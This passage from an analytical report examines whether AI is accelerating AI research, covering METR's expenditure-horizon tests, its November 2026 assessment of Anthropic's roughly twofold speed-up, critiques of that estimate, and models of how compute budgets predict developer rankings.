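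These results could still mean that the feedback condition is met. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, so each point makes experimental compute about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues left out this effect. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that when it is included, a fully automated laboratory would sustain its own acceleration across most of the plausible range for the value of smarter AI researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the laboratory would sustain its acceleration only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

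### Whether models can improve on well-tested methods

AI systems do worse when people have already worked hard on a problem. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with an expenditure horizon, the budget up to which an AI agent improves a method more cheaply than people do. Agents typically make quick progress and then run out of ideas, while people keep finding improvements.

METR tested the measure on the contest to train a small version of GPT-2 as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that each further 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then let AI agents try to improve on the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds.

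After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents had horizons between zero and $3,000, where $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of a little over 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up on a retest, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real ones. METR judged these gains small compared with what people had already spent on the problem. However, it tested agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

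Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this partly to its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to 32 H100s and little reason to be frugal, so the high share is weaker evidence for the bottleneck argument than it appears.

An AI system can speed up research without inventing anything. In TasteVal, 72% of the human experts' submissions combined published components, as did most submissions from the models' better runs. Most research is coding, tuning and testing, so a laboratory can progress much faster if its people supply the ideas and AI does the rest.

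### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about a working laboratory comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

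METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR says this difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

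*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, along with most of METR's key evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible because a list of what makes research faster would be valuable to a rival. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and which findings depended on them, so readers at least know which findings rest on evidence they can't see.

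METR's trend line is open to doubt. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew the chart and found that a single jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the old rate, also fits the data well. The jump might come from a much larger model rather than faster research. dprkay still guesses that METR is right about the current pace, and that the acceleration was closer to 1.5-fold for much of 2026.

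Anthropic's own figures are similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document gave an estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These figures are close to the threshold of twofold acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

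### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of capability growth, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. Better methods are only one source of capability growth, so to double the overall pace they must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast as before. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, with ρ near 0, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy improvements sooner, so Cotra estimates that researchers must now be sped up perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

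The match is less impressive than it looks, because people judge poorly how much AI speeds them up and Cotra's tenfold figure is a rough guess. Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree, and the argument assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

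Cotra's calculation also bears on the bottleneck debate. With ρ at −1 and unchanged experimental compute, extra labour could at most double the pace of research. So if methods at Anthropic are improving 2.5 or 3 times as fast, either the bottleneck is weaker than a ρ of −1 implies, or AI also chooses experiments better, or experimental compute has grown faster than before. Tadepalli's argument that R&D compute explains much of the acceleration supports the last possibility.

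Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is weaker than evidence that none exists, because a laboratory in the early stage of an acceleration would look much the same whether or not it would later reach a limit. With ρ at −1, for example, tripling labour from its normal level raises research effort by half, but tripling it again adds only another 20%.

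### Which budget would still be informative

An outsider could try to predict a developer's progress from its spending on final training runs, on experiments, or on running AI researchers. Spending on final runs is already the weakest guide of the three, given how much Anthropic achieved in 2026 with runs below 10^26 FLOP. The other two depend on ρ. Suppose a developer already has ten times its original research labour and the original amount of experimental compute:

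| Change | Gain in research effort, ρ = 0.5 | Gain in research effort, ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 73% | 5% |
| Twice the experimental compute | 21% | 83% |
| Twice both | 100% | 100% |

If experiments are a bottleneck, the budget for experiments predicts progress and the budget for AI systems that do research hardly matters. If those systems' labour can replace experiments, the reverse is true. Total R&D compute is the safest measure because it works in both cases and developers can move chips between the two uses.

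Using AI systems for research is no longer a trivial expense. According to dprkay, a chart from OpenAI shows that by mid-August 2026, the top tenth of its researchers by usage were each using at least $7,500 worth of tokens a day, twice as much as five weeks earlier. At the prices customers pay, that would be nearly $2 million per researcher over a working year, though OpenAI's own costs are probably far lower. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for developers' total spending on AI systems for research.

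Whether R&D compute would still correctly predict how developers rank depends mainly on r. In the simple model, if r is below 1, a developer's early lead in methods gradually stops mattering and the outcome depends on its hardware, so budgets would predict rankings better than they do today. Doubling the hardware eventually gives twice the efficiency if r is 0.5, and 16 times the efficiency if r is 0.8.

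If r is above 1, a developer with better methods can stay ahead despite having fewer chips, because its AI systems do more research per chip. The table shows how large an efficiency lead a developer needs to beat a rival with twice its hardware, and how much time that lead represents if efficiency initially improves 8× a year.

| r | Lead in efficiency needed | Equivalent head start |
|---|---|---|
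| 1 or less | no lead is enough | none |
| 1.2 | 64× | 2 years |
| 1.5 | 8× | 1 year |
| 2 | 4× | 8 months |
| 3 | 2.8× | 6 months |

So when developers' budgets differ greatly, spending still predicts their ranking unless r is well above 1. The leading developers' budgets are much closer. If r is 2, a four-month lead would offset a rival's having 1.4 times as much hardware, which is about the gap in capacity between OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025.

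This model assumes that developers keep their methods secret. If methods leak within months, rivals gain most of the same advantage, and the ranking depends on hardware again. The model also holds each developer's hardware fixed, but in practice a better AI system brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Spending would then still match capability, but partly because capable developers can raise more money, so an analyst using last year's budgets would see the change of leader too late.
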